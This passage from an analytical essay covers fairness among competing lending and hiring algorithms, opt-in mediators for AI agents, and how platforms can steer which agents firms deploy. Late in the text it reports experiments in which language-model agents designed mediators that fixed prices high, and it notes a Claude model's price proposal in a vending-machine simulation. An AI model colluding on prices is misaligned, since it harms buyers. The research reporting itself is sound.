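Suppose β is 0.1 and both lenders serve everyone in group 1, but only 40 per cent of group 0 have two lenders and the other 60 per cent have one. Deserving people in group 1 go without a loan 1 per cent of the time. In group 0, the rate is 1 per cent for those with two lenders and 10 per cent for those with one, which averages 6.4 per cent. The gap between the groups is 5.4 percentage points, and again each lender's own figures are equal for both groups.

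Proposition 2 allows the lenders to differ in accuracy. The largest gap is max(β₁, β₂) − β₁β₂, which occurs when the less accurate lender serves everyone and the more accurate one serves only one group. If their false-negative rates are 30 and 10 per cent, 30 per cent of deserving people go without a loan in the group with one lender, compared with 3 per cent in the group with both.

### Repairs that unbalance a market

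Gradwohl and colleagues also show that making unfair lenders fair can turn a fair market into an unfair one. In their Example 3, each lender refuses 10 per cent of deserving people in group 0 and 20 per cent in group 1, so neither satisfies EO. In group 0, the lenders refuse the same people. In group 1, their refusals have a correlation of 0.375, so the share whom both refuse is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.1. In both groups, then, 10 per cent of deserving people get no loan, and the market satisfies EOC by luck.

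Now a regulator tells each lender to satisfy EO. Each lender picks half of its refusals in group 1 at random and turns them into offers. If the lenders pick independently, the chance that neither picks someone both had refused is one quarter, so the share of deserving people in group 1 without a loan falls to 2.5 per cent.

| Share of deserving people | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender refuses, before | 10% | 20% |
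| Both lenders refuse, before | 10% | 10% |
| Each lender refuses, after | 10% | 10% |
| Both lenders refuse, after | 10% | 2.5% |

No deserving applicant is worse off than before, and many in group 1 are better off, so this result isn't obviously bad. The lenders bear the cost, and they also make some loans that fail to applicants they would have correctly refused before. A regulator that cared only about the gap would count the repair as a failure, but one that cared about deserving people getting loans probably wouldn't.

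The outcome in Example 4 is harder to defend. One lender serves only group 1 and makes no mistakes. The other serves both groups, makes no mistakes on group 0 and wrongly refuses, say, 10 per cent of deserving people in group 1. All deserving applicants can still get a loan, because the first lender accepts those the second wrongly refuses. The second lender doesn't satisfy EO, but it can do so by also refusing 10 per cent of deserving people in group 0. For some populations, this adjustment changes its decisions least. The people it refuses in group 0 have no other lender, so they get no loan, and no deserving person in group 1 gains anything.

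### The Lending Club experiments

Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often repairs make fairness worse, using data on about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending company, between 2007 and 2015. They trained pairs of simple classifiers to predict whether a borrower would repay in full, then adjusted the classifiers towards EO with Fairlearn, an open-source package. They ran every setting 500 times and counted how often the EOC gap was larger after the adjustment than before.

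The lenders in each pair used different types of model (a logistic regression and a decision tree), different training data (short-term and long-term loans) or both, or one of them served only part of the population. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for how often the adjustment made the market less fair.

| How the lenders differed | 300 training loans | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
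| Type of model | 75–82% | 49–58% | 26–34% |
| Training data | 76–83% | 35–44% | 13–19% |
| Both | 74–81% | 36–44% | 14–21% |
| Customers served | 52–60% | 5–10% | 0% |

So the adjustment usually made matters worse when there was little data, but not when there was a lot. Big lenders have a lot of data overall, but may have only a few hundred records for a small minority group.

These percentages include every increase in the gap, however small. In the one run that Gradwohl and colleagues describe in detail, the adjustment cut the lenders' own EO gaps from 0.60 and 3.43 percentage points to 0.40 and 0.99, while the EOC gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44, or by about four deserving borrowers in every thousand. Some of the increases may not come from the mechanisms in the theory, because an adjustment fitted to 300 loans is noisy and a gap that happens to start near zero has little room to shrink.

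The public data contains no demographic information, so the experiments treated borrowers with and without mortgages as the two groups to compare for fairness. These borrowers may differ in ways that ethnic groups, or men and women, don't. The data also leaves out applicants Lending Club refused. The experiments show that repairs can backfire on real loan data with ordinary software, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens to real minorities or how much it harms them.

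### When another firm narrows the gap

Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) had already simulated competing lenders in *Systemic Fairness* and reached a more optimistic conclusion than Gradwohl and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study fairness among several competing classifiers. The simulation had 1,000 borrowers, half in a protected group, each with a quality score equal to their chance of repaying. In each of 50 periods, 100 borrowers applied for loans, and each lender estimated their scores with some error and approved anyone above its threshold. In every two-lender scenario, the gap in acceptance between deserving members of the two groups was smaller than with either lender alone.

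The two results are compatible because they assume different gaps between the groups at each lender. Ray and colleagues gave the protected group lower scores, so each lender refused more of its deserving members. A second lender helps that group more because the first refuses its members more often. Suppose each lender refuses 40 per cent of deserving people in one group and 20 per cent in the other, and the refusals are independent. Then 16 per cent of deserving people in the first group and 4 per cent in the second are refused by both lenders, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In Proposition 1, by contrast, each lender's own gap is already zero, so a second lender can't reduce it.

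Ray and colleagues also had each lender make its own estimates for everyone, with no vendor that served only one group. They let people's scores rise by 0.05 after a repaid loan and fall by 0.05 after a default, which helped to reduce the gap over time. Even with independent lenders, the improvement in the simple calculation above depends on whether they accept most deserving people. If each lender refuses 80 per cent of deserving people in one group and 60 per cent in the other, adding a second lender widens the gap from 20 points to 28. Dwork and Ilvento give a related guarantee for individuals. Adding another fair classifier is safe if everyone already has at least an even chance of acceptance and the new classifier gives them one too.

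In a larger simulation with 20 lenders, Ray and colleagues found a gap of the kind Proposition 2 describes. The gap widened when members of the protected group applied to three randomly chosen lenders and everyone else applied to all 20. Part of that increase disappeared when the three lenders came from the half of the market with lower thresholds.

Ray and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage new firms to enter the market. This is good advice if the new firm judges applicants for itself. If a new lender instead buys its predictions for group 0 from the same vendor as every other lender, it will reject the same group 0 applicants, while group 1 applicants get another chance at a loan.

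### Do real firms refuse the same people?

The best evidence from actual firms is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants through the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model built for the position either recommends them or doesn't. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

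Some employers used the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. The pattern arises mostly because different models give similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study by Kline, Rose and Walters that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections looked independent. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would get more rejections even if every employer reviewed applications by hand. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, as they acknowledge, so nobody can calculate an EOC gap from their data.

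Using different vendors might not make firms' decisions independent either, at least if their agents run on language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Firms that use better models therefore refuse fewer deserving people, but are more likely to refuse the same ones.

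Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of those left out were presumably unsuited to it.

A market is unfair in the sense of EOC only if refusals overlap more in one group than in another, and there is less evidence of that. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, 2023) looked at medical image models for skin conditions and found racial disparities across the whole set of models, but did not find these disparities in human predictions. But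 *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike mainly for individuals, with generally smaller effects on groups.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes which ten, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect that it puts any social group at greater risk. This is a good objection to counting rejections as if every extra approval created a job. It is weaker for lending, where a bank can often lend to everyone it approves.

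It also doesn't cover firms that share an algorithm for one group only. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, studied colleges that have a fixed number of places and all rank two groups equally well. Students in the group whose scores are more correlated across colleges are more likely to end up with no place. Students with the same first choice are equally likely to get it whichever group they are in, so the whole difference comes from their chances at other colleges after a rejection. The proof is complete for two colleges, but for more than two it needs some symmetry between them.

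### What a regulator would have to ask for

A lender in the vendor example could not find the gap in its own records, because it accepts 90 per cent of deserving people in each group. It would need to know which of the people it refused had also failed to get a loan from its rival. It could close the gap by replacing the vendor's model with an equally accurate one that made independent mistakes, but it would first have to know that the rival used the same vendor. If the rival then bought the new model too, the gap would return. Neither lender can ensure a fair market alone, because the correlation depends on both.

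A regulator that wants a fair market therefore has to state its target for the market as a whole, as EOC does. The size of the gap shouldn't be the only target. If both lenders used the vendor for everyone, the gap would fall to zero, but only because the share of deserving people in group 1 with no loan had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. Requiring a minimum chance of at least one offer for deserving people in every group would rule out both this outcome and the repair in Example 4.

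Checks on single firms are still necessary, because a market average can hide unfair treatment by some of them. Under the US four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate needs scrutiny if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Every racial group passed this test when all the pymetrics positions were pooled, but Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6 per cent of individual positions failed it for Black applicants. They recommend checking each position separately and criticise the guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms because it appears to pool data from different employers.

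They also suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from vendors, because vendors can track the same applicant across employers. Hedden and Raghavan see a similar advantage in a shared algorithm, since discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The distinction between firm and market also applies to prices. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) measures fairness across a market by whether different groups of consumers opt out of buying at the same rate. For loans, even a regulator with every lender's records would have to estimate how many of the applicants refused by every lender would have repaid, because those applicants never received a loan.

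## Mediators that act for agents who opt in

A lender or seller does not control what its rival does, but a mediator acting for both firms can choose their actions together. The simplest kind of mediator acts only for firms that ask it to. Others pay, inform or restrict firms. *AI Mediators* (2025) focuses on the agent design stage, when firms are still choosing their agents' models, prompts and tools.

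Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz defined the opt-in kind formally in a 2009 paper. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the definition as

M = ((Mᵢ) for every agent i, (c_C) for every non-empty coalition C)

Here Mᵢ is the finite set of messages that agent i may send to the mediator. An agent that sends no message acts for itself. The coalition C is the set of agents that send a message, and c_C is the joint strategy the mediator plays for them, which turns their messages into an action for each member, possibly chosen at random. The mediator has a separate strategy for every possible coalition, so with two sellers, A and B, it has one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both.

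A minimal mediator allows each agent only one message, "play for me". A mediated equilibrium is a set of plans under which everyone joining is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a minimal mediator can produce any mediated equilibrium, and that in a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff.

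### The two sellers again

Suppose a mediator acts honestly for both sellers if both delegate to it, and deceptively for a seller who delegates alone. Delegating then becomes a third option in the seller table.

| | B honest | B deceptive | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A deceptive | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is honest, A earns 5 by delegating or lying and 3 by being honest. If B lies, A earns 1 by delegating or lying and 0 by being honest. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating, 1 by lying and 0 by being honest. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than lying or being honest, and it is better than both when B also delegates. The same is true for B, so both sellers have good reason to delegate, and the mediator then makes both honest.

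They also have no reason to leave together, since no cell gives both of them more than 3. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria of this stronger kind, which survive when groups of players leave at once. But mutual lying is still an equilibrium. A seller who is sure its rival will lie earns 1 whether it lies or delegates, so the mediator makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it.

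Like A's promise to be honest only if B is, this plan relies on a threat to lie to a seller's own customers. If the mediator were honest for a lone member, the rival could stay out, lie and earn 5, so joining would no longer be an equilibrium. A mediator with a rule against lying could hand control back to the lone seller, whose own agent would then lie.

### What the mediator must be able to do

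The argument assumes that sellers who join can't break the rule afterwards. Ivanov and colleagues guarantee this by running the mediator centrally, and mention cryptography as a possible alternative. In a real market, the mediator would have to control everything a member's agent tells buyers. If B could join and still send buyers false claims by email, it would earn 5 and A would earn nothing. The mediator also depends on B for the facts about B's product, so B could give it a false description to pass on to buyers.

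The mediator must also be able to tell who has joined. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) distinguishes mediators by the information available to them. A mediator that couldn't tell whether B had joined would have to act the same way for A in both cases. If it were always honest, A would lose everything to a lying rival, and if it always lied, it would achieve nothing. But the mediator doesn't need to watch what outsiders do, so its job is easier than that of an enforcer who must detect lies.

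Finally, the sellers must trust whoever runs the mediator. B would gain 2 if the operator secretly lied for B and stayed honest for A, so B could afford a bribe of up to 2. Publishing the plan helps only if A can check that the mediator follows it.

### Mediators that learn

The right plan for two sellers is easy to read off the table, but in a longer or more complicated game nobody may know it in advance. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator and the agents together by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The mediator's reward was the total reward of the agents that had joined. This was enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where the agents joined about 96 per cent of the time and, when both had joined, the mediator cooperated for them 98 per cent of the time.

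With three agents, the same mediator was vulnerable to free-riding. Each agent had one unit that it could keep or put into a pool, which doubled in value before all three shared it equally. If everyone contributes, each gains one unit. If only two use the mediator and it contributes for them, they each gain a third of a unit, while the outsider gains four thirds without contributing. The third agent therefore stays out.

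Ivanov and colleagues added two conditions to the training: members must do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders must do no better than they would by joining. In the pool game, the mediator can meet the second condition by contributing with a probability of only 75 per cent when two agents have joined, which lowers the outsider's gain to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed with a probability of 77 per cent. In a game with ten agents, the conditions raised average reward from 0.005 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

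The condition on members matters when the highest total comes at one member's expense. In one test game, the unconstrained mediator left the second player with nothing because this raised the total, and that player almost never joined. The right to refuse protects only the players, not anyone outside the game.

The length of membership also matters. In a ten-round version of the pool game with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they joined for the whole game. A firm might reasonably hesitate to give up control for that long.

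### Avoiding costly punishment

In the seller market, carrying out the threat against outsiders doesn't hurt a lone member, because it would want to lie anyway. In other games, it does hurt the members. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant booking platform. If one diner refuses to let the platform choose, the platform punishes that diner by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which spoils the evening for all of them.

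Their Pareto mediator makes no such threat. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what the delegating agents would earn from the submitted actions, then looks for actions that raise their total without leaving any of them worse off. If fewer than two delegate, it changes nothing.

Suppose both sellers delegate and submit "deceptive". Those actions would earn them 1 each, so the mediator makes both honest and they earn 3 each. If A submits "honest" instead, B would earn 5 and A nothing, and the mediator can't help A without making B worse off. So when either seller delegates and submits "deceptive", the other's best reply is to do the same.

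With two players, delegating an action to the Pareto mediator is never worse than taking it directly. This does not always hold with more players, because a player who doesn't delegate may gain more from the cooperation of those who do than it would by joining them.

McAleer and colleagues also tested agents that learned by trial and error. In a two-player game about cleaning a river so that apples would grow, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time. They never learned to delegate to the punishing one, because an agent that tried it was usually the only one delegating, and punishing the other player reduced its own reward. In the restaurant game, when the platform's ratings didn't match diners' tastes well, diners did better with the Pareto mediator than with a planner who assigned everyone a table, because they could ignore the mediator's choices.

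### Tests with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player pool game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers set prices.

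For mediation, each agent first proposed a minimal mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for each possible number of members. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the winning mediator became an extra option in the game. The agents voted on contracts in a similar way. A contract set payments between the agents that depended on their actions, and it took effect only if everyone signed.

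In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average across all models | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
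| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, partner's record and their partners' | 0.23 | |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation did worst in the three-player pool game, where it achieved 47 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 88 per cent for contracts. In the trust game it achieved 81 per cent, slightly more than contracts but less than the 89 per cent from repeated play. In a stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating is already a player's best choice if the other player cooperates, average scores were 4.96 out of 5 with the simpler form of reputation and 4.71 with mediation.

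Some agents proposed mediators that gave nobody a good reason to join, and some didn't join good ones. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation. It sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". The model dates from May 2024, so this failure is probably less of a concern with newer ones. Contracts' lead over mediation disappeared once users had switched away from the weaker models.

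Contracts also divided the gains among the stronger models less evenly than mediation did. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Both scored about 0.86 under mediation.

In a larger simulation, mediation performed best and contracts performed worse than having no mechanism. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one good but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, the researchers added four agents that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

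The average honest agent earned 1,556 units over the whole run with mediation and 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other. It earned 1,352 when agents could cut ties with cheats and find new partners, and 1,288 when a central monitor warned, fined and suspended offenders. Honest agents earned less than with talk alone under contracts (1,130), public reputation scores (1,105), a complaints system (852) and private punishment at the punisher's expense (685). When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models trying to undermine the market, mediation helped less, but trade continued.

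If both parties to a trade delegated to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen think the option of mediation deterred cheating, but agents may simply have traded directly with partners they already trusted.

Contracts probably did badly because agents had to negotiate one for each trade, whereas in CoopEval one agreement covered the whole game. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with mediation and 12,563 with talk alone. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

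Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. The prompt also favoured mediation by calling delegation an agent's "strongest tool against defection" and including a sensible mediator design as an example. Earnings were less equal under mediation than under the central monitor, with Gini coefficients of 0.22 and 0.07 respectively, where 0 means everyone earns the same.

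Agents in Ng and Shen's market cheated by not delivering goods, which the simulation's software could prevent by exchanging both sides' goods at once. Neither experiment involved false claims about a product.

### The same device as a cartel

The pricing version of the seller table has the same payoffs, so the same mediator works there. It sets a high price for both sellers if both delegate and a low price for a seller who delegates alone.

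| | B high price | B low price | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high price | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A low price | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both sellers again have good reason to join, but this time the mediator ends a price war that benefited buyers.

In practice, the mediator may be better at running a cartel than at keeping sellers honest, because software can set a price and check it without relying on what the seller says about the product. Shared pricing software, which has already led to court cases, could act as such a mediator.

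The learned mediator and the Pareto mediator would both choose high prices, since both aim to maximise their members' total payoff. The honest outcome also depends on this aim. Sellers gain from mutual honesty only because buyers become wary when both sellers lie. If buyers never noticed and two lying sellers could earn 4 each, a mediator that maximised profits would lie for both of them.

CoopEval in effect included a test of such a cartel. In its Traveler's Dilemma, each seller picks a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the other, so rational sellers end up at 2. The models averaged 2.19 without a mechanism and 4.00 with mediators they had designed and chosen themselves. The latter average rose to the maximum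 of 5.00 after users switched to the better models. The benchmark counts this as successful cooperation, although Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

The prompt described the options only as numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would refuse if the prompt made clear that they were fixing prices. The price proposal that Claude Opus 4.6 sent in the vending-machine simulation suggests that at least some models wouldn't refuse.

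### Counting the buyers

A mediator could weigh buyers' interests as well as sellers'. Suppose buyers gain 2 in total when both prices are high and 8 when both are low. High prices are then worth 8 to buyers and sellers combined and low prices are worth 10, so the mediator would choose low prices. But sellers who join would earn 1 each, the same as in a price war without the mediator. They would have no reason to join, and prices would be low whether or not they did.

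Honesty is different because it benefits both buyers and sellers. If buyers gain 4 from two honest sellers and nothing from two liars, the mediator chooses honesty, and sellers who join earn 3 instead of 1. An opt-in mediator can therefore serve buyers when the norm also raises sellers' profits. It is less promising for equal treatment in lending, where closing a gap that harms only applicants may cost lenders money.

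Sellers who already keep prices high without a mediator have even less reason to join one that would lower their prices. Buyers could make up for the sellers' loss by favouring members, but they would first need to know which sellers had joined and what the mediator did.

Who chooses the mediator also matters. In both language-model experiments, the agents that would use the mediator proposed the designs and voted on them. If sellers had to choose between a mediator that keeps prices high and one that keeps them low, they would vote for high prices, and buyers would have no vote. One safeguard is to let the mediator control product claims but not prices, although someone other than the sellers would have to enforce that limit.

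A marketplace could instead require every seller to use a mediator that takes buyers into account. A seller who must either earn 1 or leave the marketplace might well accept, but the marketplace would then be enforcing the norm, and using the mediator would no longer be voluntary.

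## Steering which agents firms deploy

A firm settles much of how its agent will treat customers when it picks the agent's model, prompt and tools. An enforcer at this design stage only has to influence a choice that each firm makes occasionally, whereas a mediator that acts for sellers must control every message they send.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, proposed intervening when firms choose which agents to deploy, and their May 2026 revision added a test on data from language models. They treat this choice as a game between firms. A firm's payoff is what it expects to earn when all the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of its own agent. They consider four tools for changing the outcome: restricting the choice of agents, paying firms, recommending agents to firms, and controlling what firms know.

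The best agent often depends on the rival's agent. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 language models play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games as "Alice" and "Bob". Mistral Large ranked 11th of the 13 models as Alice in bargaining, but it was Alice's best choice when Bob used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Banning a tool

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two firms negotiate a contract through their agents. Each firm chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs below list firm 1 first, and each is the firm's share of the deal's value minus the cost of its agent.

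| | Firm 1 strong | Firm 1 cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2 cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2 strong, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2 cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 always earns most with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but firm 1 earns 4.62 and firm 2 earns 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table.

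The ban works because the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the deal. Firm 2 buys it anyway because the tool shifts about 8 per cent of the deal's value from firm 1 to firm 2.

Under the ban, though, firm 1 gains 0.72 and firm 2 loses 0.05. Both would do better than 3.90 if they used strong models without the tool, but the platform could only force this by banning both cheap models as well, which would leave the firms no choice. The total would then be 8.14. A platform that wants the highest total would therefore ban different things from one that wants no firm to lose. Madmon and Tennenholtz picked the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

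GLEE's persuasion games bear more closely on the norm of honesty. The seller knows whether a product is good, the buyer doesn't, and the seller profits from any sale. Some sellers could send only a yes-or-no signal, while others could write free text. When sellers knew how much buyers valued a good product, free text led buyers to refuse a smaller share of bad products (about 13 percentage points lower for repeat buyers and 22 for one-off buyers) and to buy a smaller share of good ones. A marketplace could therefore protect buyers by limiting sellers' agents to a fixed format. The same rule would probably be a mistake in bargaining, where free text made outcomes slightly fairer and more efficient.

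A platform can only ban what it controls, such as the tools and models it supplies. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that banning legitimate tools may discourage innovation or lead firms to look for ways around the ban.

### Paying firms, or only promising to

The platform could charge for the price tool instead of banning it. Any fee above 0.05 would make firm 2 drop the tool. Alternatively, the platform could pay 0.05 to firm 2 to give up the tool, which would leave firm 2 as well off as before and firm 1 better off by 0.72.

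Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, calculate the least that an outsider must pay to bring about a chosen outcome. The outsider can reward players but can't fine them, forbid anything or change the rules of the game. The calculation assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning options that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. If z is the chosen outcome, the minimum total payment is

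k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)]

The cost is the sum of the most that each player could gain by being the only one to depart from z. For the price tool, firm 1 could gain nothing and firm 2 could gain 0.05, so the cost is 0.05. In the two-seller market, each seller could gain 2 by lying to customers while the other is honest, so mutual honesty costs 4 every round. An expected fine above 2 for lying would also keep both sellers honest, without that cost, but only an enforcer with power over the sellers can collect fines.

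If the chosen outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it alone, and the outsider pays nothing. The outsider still has to promise rewards, but nobody collects them. If the outcome isn't an equilibrium, the outsider has to pay something.

Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate the unpaid promise with two firms that must choose a format for their agents' negotiations. Firm 1 has a powerful model and prefers free text, while Firm 2 has a weaker one and prefers structured messages. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and both firms lose.

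| | Firm 2 free text | Firm 2 structured |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 free text | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Firm 1 structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria with a total of 8. In a third equilibrium, the firms choose at random, their formats don't match slightly more than half the time, and the expected total is about 1.8.

Suppose the platform promises 8 to any firm that uses free text while the other uses structured messages. That firm would get 6 instead of −2. Free text becomes each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing. Any bonus above 7 would work. Firm 2 needs that much because, when its rival uses structured messages, it would otherwise earn 5 by doing the same and −2 by using free text.

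The 2025 version of the proposal promised a bonus of 6 to firm 1 alone. This made free text the best choice for firm 1, but firm 2 then had to work out what firm 1 would do. The revised promise works even if neither firm thinks about the other's reasoning.

Promising a payment that never comes due could also fix a weakness of the opt-in mediator. The mediator made it possible for both sellers to be honest, but both lying remained an equilibrium. If someone promises to pay 1 to any seller that delegates while its rival doesn't, delegating against a liar earns 2 instead of 1. Delegating is then strictly the best choice for each seller, whatever its rival does. Both sellers therefore delegate, the mediator makes both honest, and no payment is due.

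These promises work only if firms trust the payer and the payer can see which agents they use. Monderer and Tennenholtz also warn about collusion, system failures and rival payers with different aims. In the format example, two firms that clashed on purpose would make 4 between them, including the bonus, compared with 8 if they matched, so they would gain from colluding only if the bonus exceeded 12. A system failure is more of a concern, because the platform would owe 8 if firm 2's agent switched to structured messages by mistake. A rival payer, such as a company that sells structured-message software, could also make a counter-promise.

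When a player has private information, an outsider may be unable to steer it with promised rewards, however large. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player should take one action in one situation and a different action in another. An outsider that can't tell the situations apart has to offer the same rewards in both, and no set of rewards produces the right action each time.

The platform's promise also affects which firm earns more. With free text, firm 1 earns 5 and firm 2 earns 3, but the platform could just as easily have promised bonuses for structured messages. A platform that sells language-model output by the word would presumably prefer free text.

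### Recommendations and private knowledge

The platform can treat the two firms more equally by tossing a coin and recommending free text to both if it lands heads and structured messages if it lands tails. A firm that ignores the recommendation while the other follows it gets −2, so both have reason to follow it. Each firm gets 4 on average, and the total is always 8. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which every player does best to follow its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs.

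The platform needs no money and no power over the firms to do this. But the result is fair only before the coin lands, when neither firm knows which will earn 5 and which 3. The difference should even out if the firms toss again for each contract, but a firm that builds its system around one format may be stuck with the result for years. Recommendations alone can't make the two sellers honest, because a seller who is advised to be honest still earns more by lying.

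The fourth tool, information design, relies on the platform knowing something that firms don't. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, N firms each choose a setting, a, for their agents, such as how varied the output should be. The platform knows users' ideal setting, θ, but the firms know only that it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A firm's payoff is −½(a − θ)². Without further information, every firm chooses 0 and loses ½ on average. If the platform announced θ, every firm would choose it and lose nothing.

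The platform in the example doesn't announce θ, because it also wants agents to differ from one another, which may make the market more robust or help it adapt to future users. Instead it sends each firm a private recommendation equal to

(1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N)) · θ + noise

where ρ is the weight the platform puts on variety. The noise pushes firms in different directions and cancels out in the average. With two firms and ρ = 1, each firm receives ¾θ plus noise, and the noise is just strong enough that the firm's best guess at θ is the recommendation itself. Each firm therefore follows it.

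On average each firm then loses ⅛, whereas it would have lost nothing if the platform had announced θ. The platform's score on its own objective rises from 0.5 to 0.5625. This may be worthwhile if variety helps users. But firms have to trust the platform that it does, and a platform with worse motives could use the same method.

### The test on bargaining agents

In GLEE's bargaining games, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In most settings, the money loses value for at least one of them after each rejection, and if they never agree, both get nothing. The dataset has about 33,700 of these games. Madmon and Tennenholtz used the average payoffs for each pair of models as the payoff table for a game in which Alice's owner and Bob's owner each choose one of the 13 models.

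Without intervention, the only equilibrium is for Alice to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table compares this with two interventions.

| | Total payoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.073 | |
| Gemini models only, with one excluded | 0.082 | 11% |
| Recommendations with vouchers | 0.095 | 30% |
| Recommendations, after subtracting vouchers | 0.088 | 20% |

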